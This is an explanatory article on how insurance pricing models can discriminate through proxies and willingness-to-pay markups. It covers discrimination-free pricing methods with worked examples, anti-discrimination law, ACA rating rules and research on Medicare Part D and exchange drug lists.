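# Price discrimination by machine-learning models in health insurance, other insurance and lending

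## How a premium is calculated and where a characteristic can enter it

Price discrimination is the practice of charging customers different prices for the same product where the difference does not reflect a difference in cost. Insurers, lenders and online sellers all have reasons to practise it, and many of them now set prices with statistical models that predict how each customer will behave. It is hardest to judge in insurance, because insurers also charge people differently when some policies cost more to provide than others. They therefore vary the premium, which is the price of a policy, according to rating factors, which are characteristics of the customer or the insured thing. A driver's accident record is clearly linked to future claims, but understanding how a characteristic without an obvious link, such as the colour of the car, could affect the premium requires knowing how an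 insurer calculates it.

### From past claims to a price

The calculation starts with the expected claim cost, the average amount an insurer expects to pay out on a policy over its term. *AI, insurance, discrimination and unfair differentiation* (Van Bekkum, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Heskes, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The insurer collects characteristics of the applicant and assigns the applicant to a risk pool, a group of customers who share those characteristics. It then multiplies how often members of the pool claimed in the past by the average size of their claims. If one driver in ten claims in a year and the average claim is 4,000 euros, the expected claim cost is 400 euros. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob both drive light cars, which do less damage in a collision, but Bob pays more because he is a senior and older drivers have had more accidents in the past.

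Insurers need to adjust past claims before using them as a forecast. The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of US state lawmakers, defines the steps in its model law for states, the *Property/Casualty Insurance Modernization Act* (2026). The insurer first "develops" its losses by replacing today's estimates for unsettled claims with what those claims will probably cost in the end. It then "trends" them by projecting the amounts forward to the period in which the new policies will run. The result includes the cost of settling claims but not other expenses or profit.

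The insurer then adds its expenses, which are the cost of winning customers and collecting premiums, overheads, taxes and fees. *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary* (Frees and Huang, 2021) also includes the cost of capital, since an insurer has to keep money in reserve to fund its operation. Actuaries call the sum of expected claims, expenses and the cost of capital the technical price. If expected claims are 400 euros, expenses 75 and the cost of capital 25, the technical price is 500 euros.

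The price quoted to the customer may still differ from the technical price. Insurers have long used their judgement to adjust technical prices, based on competitors' rates and how many customers would leave. Price optimisation replaces that judgement with a model of how customers react to the price. A characteristic can therefore affect a premium through either the cost estimate or the commercial adjustment that follows, and it is not possible to tell which from the premium alone.

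### Different costs and different prices

An insurer that charges Bob more than Alice because his expected claims are higher is using risk classification, which means charging groups different premiums because their expected claim costs differ. Two policies with identical cover can still be different products if one costs the insurer more to provide, so Frees and Huang count policies as identical only if their production costs are also equal. They borrow the term "non-risk price discrimination" from the actuarial writer Thomas for price differences that remain when cover and risk are the same. Expenses also matter, because winning a new customer generally costs an insurer more than keeping an existing one. On cost alone, a renewal should therefore be slightly cheaper than a first policy. If it is more expensive and the risk has not changed, neither risk nor these expenses can explain the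 higher price.

Air travel, the usual comparison, fits insurance badly because an insurer's cost depends on who buys, while a seat costs the airline much the same whoever sits in it. Charging business travellers more may also let more people fly, since a cheap fare can fill a seat that would otherwise be empty. Huang adds in *The Price of Loyalty* that lower insurance prices for the price-sensitive bring few new customers into the market, because cover is often compulsory and most people buy it even where it is not. This point is strongest for compulsory car insurance and weaker for cover that many people go without, such as pet insurance. Using applicants' answers to judge how high a price they will tolerate also raises a question of trust, because the law obliges them to disclose their circumstances truthfully so that the insurer can assess the risk.

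Insurers look hard for new rating factors because the cost of insuring someone depends on the buyer. Suppose two groups of equal size have members who cost 400 and 600 a year. An insurer that charges everyone 500 breaks even. A rival then finds a characteristic that separates the groups, without needing to know why it predicts cost, and offers the lower-cost group a premium of 450. Those customers leave, and the first insurer now collects 500 from people who cost 600. Frees and Huang call this cream skimming.

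### Four routes for an unlikely characteristic

A characteristic with no evident bearing on the risk can enter a price by coincidence. It can also enter as a proxy, a variable that affects the price because it correlates with something the model does not observe or is not allowed to use. A proxy may stand in for a real cause of claims, a protected attribute, or the customer's willingness to pay.

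An insurer that tests many characteristics will find some that correlate with claims only by chance. If it tests 10,000 characteristics unrelated to claims, about 500 will pass the conventional five per cent threshold for statistical significance. A second test on fresh data removes most of these but still leaves about 25. Van Bekkum and colleagues mention birth months and house numbers as characteristics that may show such chance correlations. An insurer has a commercial motive to remove them, because a factor that predicts nothing will misprice next year's policies. Until it does, a customer who pays a surcharge based on such a factor cannot tell it from a sound one.

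In a hypothetical example from the same authors, a car insurer uses colour as a proxy for a real cause of risk. The insurer finds that cars of a certain colour produce higher claims, then discovers that the colour matches many houses in certain cities, which makes the cars hard for other road users to see in some light. It puts owners of these cars in a separate risk pool and charges them more. The correlation is genuine and the insurer understands it, but a customer who enters the colour on a form sees the price rise without learning why. The proxy is also coarse, because if the insurer prices on colour alone, someone who drives the same car in a town with different houses pays the surcharge without running the extra risk.

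*Discrimination and AI in Insurance* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 999 Dutch adults rated the fairness and logic of pricing practices, including pricing by car colour, on a five-point scale. Only pricing on driving behaviour recorded by a tracker and pricing on the car's maximum speed scored above the midpoint for fairness. Respondents found house numbers the least logical basis for a car premium. Across all the practices, ratings of logic accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in ratings of fairness, though the same people gave both ratings in the same sitting. The one-sentence scenarios did not explain why a factor might matter, so the survey measures reactions to unexplained prices, which are what most customers see.

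A house number may be less arbitrary than it looks. *Consumers consider price discrimination by insurers to be unfair*, a Radboud University news article on van Bekkum's doctoral research, reports that insurers point to a correlation with, for example, neighbourhood income or crime. An odd-looking factor could be a proxy or a coincidence, and telling which requires examining the data behind it.

Protected attributes are characteristics, such as sex or ethnicity, that the law forbids or restricts as a ground for different treatment. An insurer may leave sex out of its model and still charge by engine size, and Frees and Huang note that in many studies men prefer cars with big engines. A surcharge on big engines then falls mostly on men. Part of the surcharge may be justified, if powerful cars cause costlier accidents whoever drives them, and part may recover the average difference in cost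 between the sexes. Separating the two parts takes some mathematics, which a health premium that depends on sex can illustrate. Several variables together can also reveal a protected attribute. *OptiGrad* (2024), a paper on price optimisation, gives the example of the driver's occupation combined with the size and colour of the car, which could bring gender bias into a premium. An insurer may not know this is happening, and checking is difficult because it often does not hold data on the protected attribute. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) points out that calculating a premium free of such effects typically requires that data.

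Willingness to pay, the highest price a customer would accept before declining or leaving, concerns the commercial adjustment and has nothing to do with claims. What a seller can estimate in practice is the price elasticity, the percentage fall in purchases when the price rises by one per cent. Let *c* be the cost of serving a customer, *p* the price and *e* a constant elasticity above 1. A one per cent price rise earns the seller an extra one per cent of *p* on each customer who stays, and it drives away *e* per cent of customers, each of whom was worth *p* − *c*. For a very small rise, gain and loss balance at the most profitable price, so that *p* = *e* × (*p* − *c*). Rearranged, this gives the markup rule:

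*p* = *c* × *e* / (*e* − 1)

Suppose two people each cost an insurer 500. If the price elasticity of demand among customers like the first is 5, the profit-maximising price is 500 × 5 / 4 = 625. If it is 2.5 among customers like the second, the price is 500 × 2.5 / 1.5 = 833. The second person pays 208 (a third) more than the first for the same cover and the same risk. Strong competition limits this kind of pricing because it raises the elasticity, which brings the price closer to cost.

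The rule is a simplification. Elasticities are not constant, and the models that Frees and Huang describe cover several future periods and include competitors' prices. But the rule shows why almost any data on customer behaviour can be worth money to an insurer. Huang lists digital engagement, shopping habits and inertia, and warns that these can correlate with old age, low income or poor internet access. A model built only to identify customers who will not switch may therefore pick out disadvantaged people.

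### What machine learning adds

None of these routes requires a modern algorithm. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022) quotes a 1977 complaint that underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, relied on "cheap screening indicators" instead of solid information about applicants. The standard tool since then has been regression, in which an analyst chooses the variables and the form of their relation to claims, and the computer estimates the size of each effect. A simple car model might multiply the base premium by 1.5 for young drivers and by 1.2 for powerful cars, so a young driver of a powerful car pays 1.8 times the base. If such drivers actually cost 2.5 times the base, the two factors interact, and the model won't capture the interaction unless the analyst adds a term for it.

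A machine-learning model searches for combinations of variables itself. With 50 variables there are 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible triples, far more than anyone would examine by hand. The model can also handle many more variables and fit relationships whose shape nobody specified in advance. For example, claims might fall with age, level off and rise again, with a different pattern in cities. Van Bekkum and colleagues observe that such models may identify new attributes that indicate risk without the insurer defining them first. This can make predictions more accurate, but it also creates more patterns that could arise by chance and gives the model more ways to reconstruct sex or ethnicity from permitted data.

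Van Bekkum (2026), in *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence*, finds that most European insurers are hesitant to use machine learning for underwriting, though British firms are ahead of Dutch ones. One British insurer pre-approves customers for life insurance using bank account data and credit ratings. The thesis attributes much of the danger to the use of vast datasets to make decisions about people, whatever the technique. This seems right, since a plain regression on a badly chosen variable can do everything described above, only with fewer variables at a time.

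### The basic legal standards

US states regulate insurance, and their rating laws commonly require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or "unfairly discriminatory". Under the model law of the state insurance commissioners' association, which Frees and Huang quote, discrimination is unfair when price differences "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". An insurer could therefore charge more for cars of a certain colour if claims data showed that they cost more to insure, but could not charge customers more because they are unlikely to leave. Huang counts about 20 states that have introduced bans on price optimisation in personal insurance since 2015.

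Proxies for protected attributes are harder to judge by whether a rate reflects expected costs, because they may predict claims well. US law has the concept of disparate impact, where a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, but the NCOIL model act does not adopt it. The act treats proxy discrimination as unfair even where the rate is actuarially justified, and defines it as the "intentional substitution of a neutral factor" for race, colour, creed, national origin or sexual orientation, for the purpose of discriminating. This definition does not cover proxies for sex, or a model that infers ethnicity from a postcode without anyone intending it to.

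Under European law, a practice can be discriminatory whether or not the insurer intended it. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute, and the EU directives allow insurers no exception for sex or ethnicity. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. An insurer may defend such a practice by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary, and evidence about claims can support this defence. An apparently neutral practice can also be direct discrimination. Van Bekkum describes a Dutch insurer that excluded people living in caravans from home insurance, which the Dutch equality body held to be direct discrimination on grounds of ethnicity because of its effect on Roma.

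Insurers have more freedom to use characteristics that are not legally protected. For insurance, the EU directives cover only sex and ethnicity, though many member states protect additional characteristics. A Dutch life insurer asked the same equality body whether it could charge more in poorer postcodes, arguing that poorer people die earlier on average. The body allowed it because income was not a protected characteristic.

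## How a health premium can depend on sex when sex is left out

Smoking can act as a proxy for sex in a health premium, as engine size can in a car premium. In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) show how this happens and how to correct it. They take the protected attributes as given by law, such as sex, which the EU bans as a rating factor.

### Three prices for the same customer

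Suppose a health insurer covers equal numbers of smokers and non-smokers. Women cost it 1,200 a year on average and men 800, whether or not they smoke. Women make up 80 per cent of the smokers and 20 per cent of the non-smokers.

Let x stand for the characteristics the insurer may use (here only smoking), d for the protected attribute (here sex) and Y for a customer's claims over the year. An insurer free to use everything would charge the best-estimate price, which is the expected value E of the claims for customers who share both x and d:

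m(x,d) = E[Y | x,d]

Every woman would pay 1,200 and every man 800, whether or not they smoke.

If the insurer instead deletes the sex column and averages claims by smoking status, it charges what Lindholm and colleagues call the unawareness price. Smokers are a mixture of women and men, so their average cost depends on P(d | x), the share of each sex among people with characteristic x:

m(x) = sum over d of m(x,d) × P(d | x)

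Smokers: 0.8 × 1,200 + 0.2 × 800 = 1,120

Non-smokers: 0.2 × 1,200 + 0.8 × 800 = 880

Smokers now pay 240 more, although smoking adds nothing to the insurer's costs. The average woman pays 1,072 and the average man 928, so 144 of the original 400 difference between the sexes remains. A man who smokes overpays the most, because he pays 1,120 but costs the insurer 800.

The discrimination-free price keeps the separate cost estimates for women and men but applies the same weights, P*(d), to every customer:

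h(x) = sum over d of m(x,d) × P*(d)

The simplest choice for P* is each sex's share of the whole portfolio, which is half here. Smokers and non-smokers then both pay 0.5 × 1,200 + 0.5 × 800 = 1,000. The insurer needs to know customers' sex to estimate the costs, but it can quote a price without knowing an applicant's sex.

The paper illustrates this with invented claim counts in which smoking has a small effect. Women claim more often than men, and they make up 85 per cent of the smokers but 30 per cent of the non-smokers. With sex left out, smokers make 0.229 claims a year and non-smokers 0.176. If the rates for men and women are instead averaged using the same weights for smokers and non-smokers, the figures become 0.200 and 0.184. About 70 per cent of the apparent effect of smoking was therefore an effect of sex.

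Lindholm and colleagues call this inference "indirect discrimination", but they use the term only for proxy discrimination, a price difference that arises because permitted variables let a model infer a protected attribute. In law, indirect discrimination also requires a disadvantage to the protected group, and they accept that the law may not require their correction when the group is not disadvantaged.

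### When smoking does raise costs

Now suppose that smoking adds 300 a year to the costs of women and men alike. With sex left out, smokers pay 0.8 × 1,500 + 0.2 × 1,100 = 1,420 and non-smokers still pay 880. The difference is 540, of which smoking causes only 300. The discrimination-free prices are 1,300 and 1,000, which differ by the 300 that smoking adds.

Leaving sex out can also understate the effect of smoking. If women are 20 per cent of smokers and 80 per cent of non-smokers, the premium is 1,180 for smokers and 1,120 for non-smokers. Smokers pay only 60 more because most of them are men, whose lower costs offset most of the added cost of smoking.

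| Effect of smoking on cost | Women among smokers | Sex left out: smoker / non-smoker | Discrimination-free: smoker / non-smoker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1,120 / 880 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Adds 300 | 80% | 1,420 / 880 | 1,300 / 1,000 |
| Adds 300 | 20% | 1,180 / 1,120 | 1,300 / 1,000 |

Women and men can still pay different premiums on average under discrimination-free prices. In the second row, women pay 1,240 on average and men 1,060, because more women than men smoke and smokers cost more to insure. Some group fairness criteria, which have a different aim, would require these averages to be equal.

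The 300 surcharge also has a causal interpretation if no unmeasured factor affects both smoking and claims, although sex may affect both. The discrimination-free price with portfolio weights then equals the expected claims if someone could set customers' smoking status without changing anything else about them. If smokers also drink more and the insurer has no data on drinking, the formula still stops smoking from acting as a proxy for sex, but part of the surcharge will reflect drinking.

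### Why more variables reveal more

In the example, smoking is four times as common among women as among men. Suppose the insurer adds two more characteristics that have the same pattern and do not affect costs. Suppose also that the three characteristics are independent of one another within each sex. If the insurer looks at only one characteristic, a customer who has it is a woman with 80 per cent probability. If it looks at two and the customer has both, the probability is 94 per cent, and with all three it is 98.5 per cent. The unawareness price for such a customer rises from 1,120 to 1,176 and then to 1,194, almost the 1,200 that the insurer would charge a woman if it used sex openly.

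A premium can depend on sex even if the model is given no data on sex. The model is fitted to predict claims, and combinations of characteristics that are common among women go with higher claims. Lindholm and colleagues prove that, of all prices based only on permitted variables, the unawareness price is closest to the best-estimate price. The gap between the two prices generally narrows as the permitted variables reveal more about sex. A flexible model that searches for combinations by itself therefore predicts claims better partly by inferring sex from the permitted variables. For this reason, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) expect proxy discrimination to become a more fundamental challenge to anti-discrimination law as AI improves and datasets grow.

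*Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) sets out two conditions that must both hold for inferring sex to affect prices. The permitted variables must carry information about sex, and expected costs must still differ by sex among people with the same values of those variables. If the insurer measures the real causes of the cost difference, the second condition fails and guessing a customer's sex no longer helps to predict claims.

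Lindholm and colleagues simulated a health insurance portfolio of 100,000 people in which only women aged 20 to 40 had childbirth costs, smoking had no effect on those costs, and about 80 per cent of smokers were women. Neural networks trained without data on sex charged smokers more for childbirth. Simpler regressions fitted the costs badly but also charged smokers more. The correction removed the extra charge in both cases.

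Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, had already proposed a correction that Lindholm and colleagues describe as essentially the same. The paper covers statistical models that assign prices or eligibility in general, where variables such as postcodes and credit scores are contentious because they correlate with race, sex or age. One response is to ban these variables. In the example where smoking adds 300, banning smoking as a factor would make everyone pay 1,150, and the insurer would lose a genuine predictor of cost as well as a proxy for sex. Pope and Sydnor's method removes the proxy effect and predicts better than a ban.

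This works because, in a regression that omits sex, the coefficient on smoking absorbs part of the effect of sex, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. When the regression includes sex, the coefficient on smoking is 300. The insurer can then quote prices using the same average value of sex for every customer. Lindholm and colleagues extended the idea to any statistical model and addressed the possibility that the corrected premiums do not cover claims. Prince and Schwarcz list a legal requirement to use such models as a possible remedy.

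### What the correction costs

The discrimination-free price predicts claims less accurately than the unawareness price. In the first example, where smoking has no effect, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between a customer's price and expected cost is 200 for the discrimination-free price and 160 for the unawareness price. If one insurer charges the discrimination-free price, a rival that charges the unawareness price can attract its non-smokers by offering them 880 instead of 1,000. The first insurer is then left with smokers who pay 1,000 and cost 1,120 on average. Adopting the discrimination-free price would therefore be risky for an insurer if its rivals did not do the same, though a rule that bound all insurers would remove this particular risk.

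The corrected premiums may also add up to the wrong total, but only if smoking adds different amounts to women's and men's claims. Suppose it adds 500 for women and 100 for men, and women are again 80 per cent of smokers. Claims average 1,210 per customer, while the discrimination-free premiums of 1,300 for smokers and 1,000 for non-smokers average 1,150. The insurer is 60 short per customer because most smokers are women, and smoking raises women's claims more than men's.

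Lindholm and colleagues offer three ways to close such a shortfall. Adding 60 to every premium gives 1,360 for smokers and 1,060 for non-smokers. Raising every premium by the same percentage gives 1,368 and 1,052. Increasing the weight on women from 50 to 60 per cent gives 1,380 and 1,040. All three cover the claims without using an applicant's sex, and they find no standard reason to prefer one. In their simulated portfolio the choice made little difference, because the shortfall was only 0.2 per cent.

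The choice of P* can matter much more. In the same example, putting all the weight on women gives a smoking surcharge of 500, and putting it all on men gives 100. Both prices count as discrimination-free, because the definition requires only that the weights be the same for everyone. Portfolio shares are a natural choice and have the causal justification described above. But they differ between insurers, so two companies with identical cost estimates could charge the same smoker different surcharges because one has more female customers.

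Small groups cause another difficulty, since the insurer has to estimate costs for each sex separately. In the paper's invented data, male smokers made only four claims. A fifth claim would raise the discrimination-free rate for all smokers from 0.200 to 0.223, but the unawareness rate only from 0.229 to 0.236. Some groups have no members. For example, if education is a rating factor and one category is "girls' college", there are no men from whom to estimate a cost, so the insurer has to drop the variable or assume a cost that it cannot check.

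The largest practical obstacle is the need for data on the protected attribute. An insurer may well know its customers' sex, but it rarely knows their religion or sexual orientation. Customers may find such questions intrusive and answer them untruthfully, and collecting the answers could itself be challenged legally.

### Pricing with partial or scrambled data

One reply is that the insurer needs the protected attribute for only some of its customers. *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that takes only the permitted variables as input. For each customer, it estimates one cost for each value of the protected attribute, such as one for a woman and one for a man. It also learns to predict the attribute for customers who did not disclose it, so their data still contribute to the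 training. The insurer then averages each customer's cost estimates with fixed weights, as before.

On synthetic data with complete information, this network was about as accurate as a conventional one. When some information was missing, it did far better than a network trained only on the complete records, including when the gaps were not random. Its advantage was greatest when most of the information was missing, which is the most likely situation in practice. The method infers the attribute during training, however, and customers who withheld it may object even if the inference never affects their own quote.

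Another response is to add random errors to the data on customers' sex. In *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, a trusted third party holds a label for each customer's sex that is correct only with probability π. The insurer sends the third party the claims and the permitted variables, and the third party trains the model and returns the prices. No single label proves a customer's sex, but the third party can correct for the errors because they follow a known pattern.

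Two group averages can illustrate the correction, although the paper applies it when training the model. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, women cost 1,200 on average, men cost 800, and π = 0.9. Customers labelled as women then cost 0.9 × 1,200 + 0.1 × 800 = 1,160 on average, and those labelled as men cost 840. The scrambling has shrunk the difference from 400 to 320, which is 2π − 1 = 0.8 times its true size, so dividing by 0.8 recovers the true difference.

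The calculation depends on knowing π. Someone who believed it was 0.8 would divide by 0.6 and get 533, which is 133 too high. Someone who believed it was 1 would leave the difference at 320, which is only 80 too low. Underestimating π therefore causes a larger error than overestimating it by the same amount, and the same was true in the paper's experiments. When π was estimated from 1,338 health records supplied with a machine-learning textbook, the estimate was too low at all three noise levels tested. More scrambling improved privacy but made the cost estimates less accurate, especially when π fell from 0.8 to 0.7.

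### How much of a real premium works through a proxy

The size of the proxy effect determines whether these difficulties are worth facing. Abootalebi and colleagues measure it by splitting a price change into a direct effect and a proxy effect. In the formula for the unawareness price, x appears once in the cost estimate m(x,d) and once in the probability P(d | x). Changing x only in the cost estimate gives the direct effect, and changing it only in the probability gives the proxy effect. In the second row of the table above, a non-smoker who takes up smoking pays 540 more. The direct effect is 300, and the proxy effect is the rise in the probability of being a woman times the cost difference between the sexes, (0.8 − 0.2) × 400 = 240. When the two effects interact, the method averages over a gradual move from the old profile to the new one, so they still add up to the whole change.

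They applied this to a European insurance dataset of about 172,600 policyholders with eleven rating factors, whose names they had to conceal. The factors revealed little about sex. Given a random woman and a random man, a model could correctly identify the woman 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers then changed one factor at a time for 1,000 policyholders. The median direct effect was 9.6 per cent of the average premium, and the median proxy effect was 0.24 per cent. A small proxy effect was to be expected because women's expected claims were only 7.7 per cent higher than those of otherwise similar men, so even a perfect guess of a customer's sex could not have moved the price by much more than that.

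In a public car insurance dataset, women's expected claims were about 33 per cent lower than men's, but the proxy effect was again small because age was a weak predictor of sex. The researchers used only age to predict sex, so this test could not detect what a model might infer from several variables together. When they simulated a link between age and sex about ten times as strong, the proxy effects grew about tenfold. They warn against generalising from either portfolio.

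Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, measure proxy discrimination across a whole portfolio. They find the price closest to the actual price that consists of a constant plus the best-estimate prices, weighted in the same way for everyone. The measure is the average squared difference between the two, divided by the variance of the actual prices, and runs from 0 to 1. For the unawareness prices in the table, it is 1 in the first row, where smoking acts only as a proxy, and (240 / 540)², or 0.20, in the second.

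In the third row the measure is zero, although the unawareness price includes a smoking surcharge of only 60, one fifth of the 300 that smoking adds to costs. This is because the definition also allows prices that pass on only part of a cost difference. Yet non-smokers in that row pay 1,120 instead of 1,000 because most of them are women. A score of zero therefore does not guarantee that customers pay what they would under the 2022 formula with portfolio weights.

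The paper tests the measure on a multinational insurer's car insurance data from around the year 2000. The insurer had recorded customers' ethnicity to monitor who was buying insurance, but did not use it for pricing. Few insurers hold such records, which makes any duty to test for discrimination, such as Colorado's, harder to meet. The portfolio contained 41,608 claims over 165,511 insured years. One of the five ethnic groups made 0.36 claims per insured year and the others between 0.23 and 0.26.

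With ethnicity left out, the measure was 0.00277. It is a ratio of squares, and its square root is 0.053, so the typical distortion was about 5 per cent of the standard deviation of prices. The authors consider this distortion material. Differences between the groups' average prices accounted for 6.4 per cent of the variance of prices before the correction and 5.3 per cent after it, so most of the difference between groups remained.

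The proxy effect affected young drivers in the group with the highest claim rate most. For some members of that group, the model's prediction exceeded the proxy-free benchmark by up to 0.06 claims a year, compared with a portfolio average of 0.25. One rating factor, left unnamed for commercial reasons, contributed most to the effect. Two others appeared to reduce it, so deleting every variable correlated with ethnicity could have made the problem worse.

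## Health premiums where the law limits the rating factors

Lawmakers can also list the rating factors that insurers may use and forbid all others. In the United States, the Affordable Care Act (ACA) of 2010 does this for health cover that people buy for themselves (the individual market) and for cover that small employers, generally those with up to 50 employees, buy for their staff. Premiums in these two markets may vary only by age, tobacco use, area and family size.

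### Four permitted factors

The limits took effect in January 2014. According to *Market Rating Reforms*, a summary by CMS, the federal agency that oversees these markets, an insurer may charge the oldest adults up to three times as much as the youngest, and tobacco users up to one and a half times as much as non-users. If one of the youngest adults, a non-smoker, pays $300 a month, a smoker in the oldest group in the same area can pay at most 300 × 3 × 1.5 = $1,350 for the same plan. States may set stricter limits, and New York and Vermont do not let insurers vary premiums by age.

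The US Department of Health and Human Services' proposed rule, *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act; Health Insurance Market Rules; Rate Review* (2012), listed health status, medical history, sex and industry of employment among the factors that insurers would have to stop using. According to the proposal, 43 states let insurers in the individual market set prices by health status, and 40 in practice allowed some form of pricing by sex.

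A closed list of rating factors is harder to get around than a ban on particular attributes, because an insurer cannot add occupation, shopping habits and dozens of other variables that together reveal an applicant's sex. Smoking can still act as a proxy for sex, as in the example in the previous section, and area for ethnicity or income.

### Community rating and risk adjustment

The ACA rule is a form of community rating, under which everyone in a market pays the same premium, or one that varies only by a few permitted factors. Suppose two people of the same age in the same area cost their insurer $2,000 and $8,000 a year, and each pays $5,000. An insurer that covers both gains $3,000 on the first, loses $3,000 on the second and breaks even. If they choose different insurers, one company keeps the gain and the other bears the loss. Insurers must accept every applicant, but each has a reason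 to make its plans attractive to people with low costs and unattractive to people with high costs.

Risk adjustment is meant to remove that reason by moving money from insurers with healthier customers to insurers with sicker ones. A transfer of 3,000 from the first company to the second lets both break even. The regulator calculates the transfer with a formula that predicts costs from characteristics such as age and diagnoses, and the prediction may be wrong. If the formula predicts costs of 3,000 and 7,000 for the two people, the transfer is only 2,000. The first company still makes 1,000 on the healthy person, and the second still loses 1,000 on the sick person.

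### Age and willingness to pay

Insurers may vary premiums by age because older people cost more on average. Age also predicts how strongly customers react to price, so higher premiums for older people can reflect higher markups as well as higher costs. Ericson and Starc (2012), in *Pricing Regulation and Imperfect Competition on the Massachusetts Health Insurance Exchange*, separated markup from cost on the marketplace that Massachusetts opened in 2007, which later served as a model for the ACA's exchanges. Massachusetts capped the oldest customers' premiums at twice those of the youngest.

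Price sensitivity is hard to measure because expensive plans are often better in ways the data do not record. Ericson and Starc used the fact that insurers in Massachusetts changed their prices only at ages ending in 0 or 5. People aged 39 and 40 probably want much the same plan, but they faced different prices, so the researchers could attribute a sudden change in choices at 40 to price. They studied people aged 27 and over who bought individual cover on the exchange for the first time in November and December 2009.

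The youngest customers were about twice as sensitive to price as the oldest. People aged 45 to 49 cost insurers about 20 per cent more than people aged 27 to 30, but their premiums were 40 per cent higher. The researchers did not have the insurers' accounts and took the cost figures from a national survey of medical spending, so the split between cost and markup is approximate. In a simulation without a limit on pricing by age, insurers earned about $100 a month, a fifth of the price, on each of the oldest customers and very little on the youngest.

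A limit on the age ratio therefore restricts markups as well as differences in cost. In the simulations, customers of 45 and over cost 2.75 times as much to insure as younger ones. If competition were perfect, a limit of 2.75 to 1 would change nothing, because prices would already match costs. With the markups that Ericson and Starc estimated, that limit raised younger customers' premiums by 7 per cent. The Massachusetts limit of 2 to 1 raised them by 22 per cent.

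Older customers gained more than younger ones lost because younger customers' greater sensitivity to price kept the single price low. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of young customers, who cost 200 a month, and older ones, who cost 500, and must charge everyone the same. The average cost is 350. If the young are twice as sensitive to price, a small price rise drives away two young customers for every older one, so the insurer avoids an average of (2 × 200 + 500) / 3 = 300 in claims per lost customer. The most profitable price is therefore 300 plus a markup. In the simulation, unregulated premiums were around $200 for younger customers and $600 for older ones, but a single price for all ages was only about $300, well below their average of $400. Insurers lost money at that price, so a market with such a rule might not last.

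It would also depend on young people staying insured. Massachusetts fined residents who went without cover. When Ericson and Starc removed this penalty from the simulation with a single price for all ages, about 60 per cent of healthy younger customers left, as did 45 per cent of those in poor health. Congress cut the equivalent federal penalty to zero from 2019. Risk adjustment cannot fully solve the problem, because it compensates insurers for differences in cost but does not change differences in price sensitivity. Even with perfect risk adjustment, all the younger customers could leave, but only if their decision to insure was far more sensitive to price than most earlier studies had found.

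### Customers who do not compare plans

Private insurers offer the plans in Medicare Part D, the US programme of subsidised drug cover used mainly by people aged 65 and over. An insurer cannot charge members of the same plan different premiums according to their health or loyalty. But it can raise the premium of an old plan whose members rarely leave and open a cheaper one for people choosing for the first time.

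Ericson (2014), in *Consumer Inertia and Firm Pricing in the Medicare Part D*, found this pattern in enrolment and price data from the programme's first five years. Older plans cost about 10 per cent more than comparable new ones. People also tended to remain in the plan they were first assigned by default, which suggests that many stayed through inertia rather than because the plan suited them.

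The markup rule from the first section shows why insurers profit from members' inertia. Suppose a plan costs 100 per member to provide and the price elasticity among members who compare plans is 6. If everyone compares, the most profitable price is 100 × 6 / 5 = 120. If half the members never look at other plans, the elasticity for the whole plan falls to 3 and the most profitable price rises to 100 × 3 / 2 = 150, which members who compared plans and still chose this one also pay.

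*The impact of consumer inattention on insurer pricing* (Ho, Hogan and Scott Morton, 2017) estimated the size of this effect from the plan choices and drug claims of people in New Jersey who received no low-income subsidy. These people tended to switch when their health or their own plan changed, but reacted much less when other plans became cheaper. The researchers therefore modelled the decision in two steps, with members comparing plans only after something prompts them to look. New entrants have to choose a plan, so following them from their first choice onwards helped to distinguish inattention from a lasting preference for one plan.

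Ho and colleagues then calculated what insurers would charge if every member compared plans each year. The average member would have saved $1,050 over the three years from 2007 to 2009. The government would have saved $1.3 billion if the result held nationwide, because its subsidy depends on the insurers' bids. That is about 1 per cent of what it spent subsidising these members.

Rising drug costs do not seem to explain the increase in premiums. Average premiums in the data rose by 62.8 per cent between 2006 and 2009, while drug costs per member grew by only 1.8 per cent after rebates from 2007 to 2010, according to official estimates. The savings estimate is less certain, because the model treats each year separately. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that insurers may set low prices at first to win members and raise them later, in which case some of the high premiums would make up for earlier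 discounts.

### Drug lists that deter costly patients

Where insurers cannot charge sick people more, they can still design plans that sick people will avoid. *Scope and Incentives for Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets* lists several methods, such as leaving out hospitals or doctors that appeal to people with a particular illness, imposing waiting times, and setting high charges for certain drugs. Drug charges are especially useful because people with a chronic illness know which drugs they will need and can check what the plan charges for them before they enrol.

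In *Screening in Contract Design*, Geruso, Layton and Prinz (2017) examined whether insurers on the ACA exchanges used drug lists in this way. They first applied the regulator's payment formulas to a large sample of health claims to estimate how much revenue each patient would have brought an insurer, then compared this with the patient's costs. For most types of drug the two amounts were close. Patients who took a vasodilator for angina cost about $24,000 a year and brought in about $25,000, only a small part of it from their premiums. For a few groups the gap was large. Patients on biological response modifiers, a class that includes the multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone, cost $61,000 and brought in $47,000, a loss of $14,000 each.

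The researchers then compared the drug lists of every exchange plan in 2015 with those of large employers that pay for their staff's care themselves. These employers have no similar reason to drive patients away, so the comparison helps to account for other reasons to restrict a drug, such as poor value for money. In the 5 per cent of drug classes that insurers had most reason to avoid, exchange plans were about 30 percentage points more likely to restrict a drug by putting it in the most expensive tier, requiring approval or other checks before paying for it, or not covering it. A patient on such a drug could pay more than $1,000 a month until reaching the annual limit, which was $6,850 for one person in 2016.

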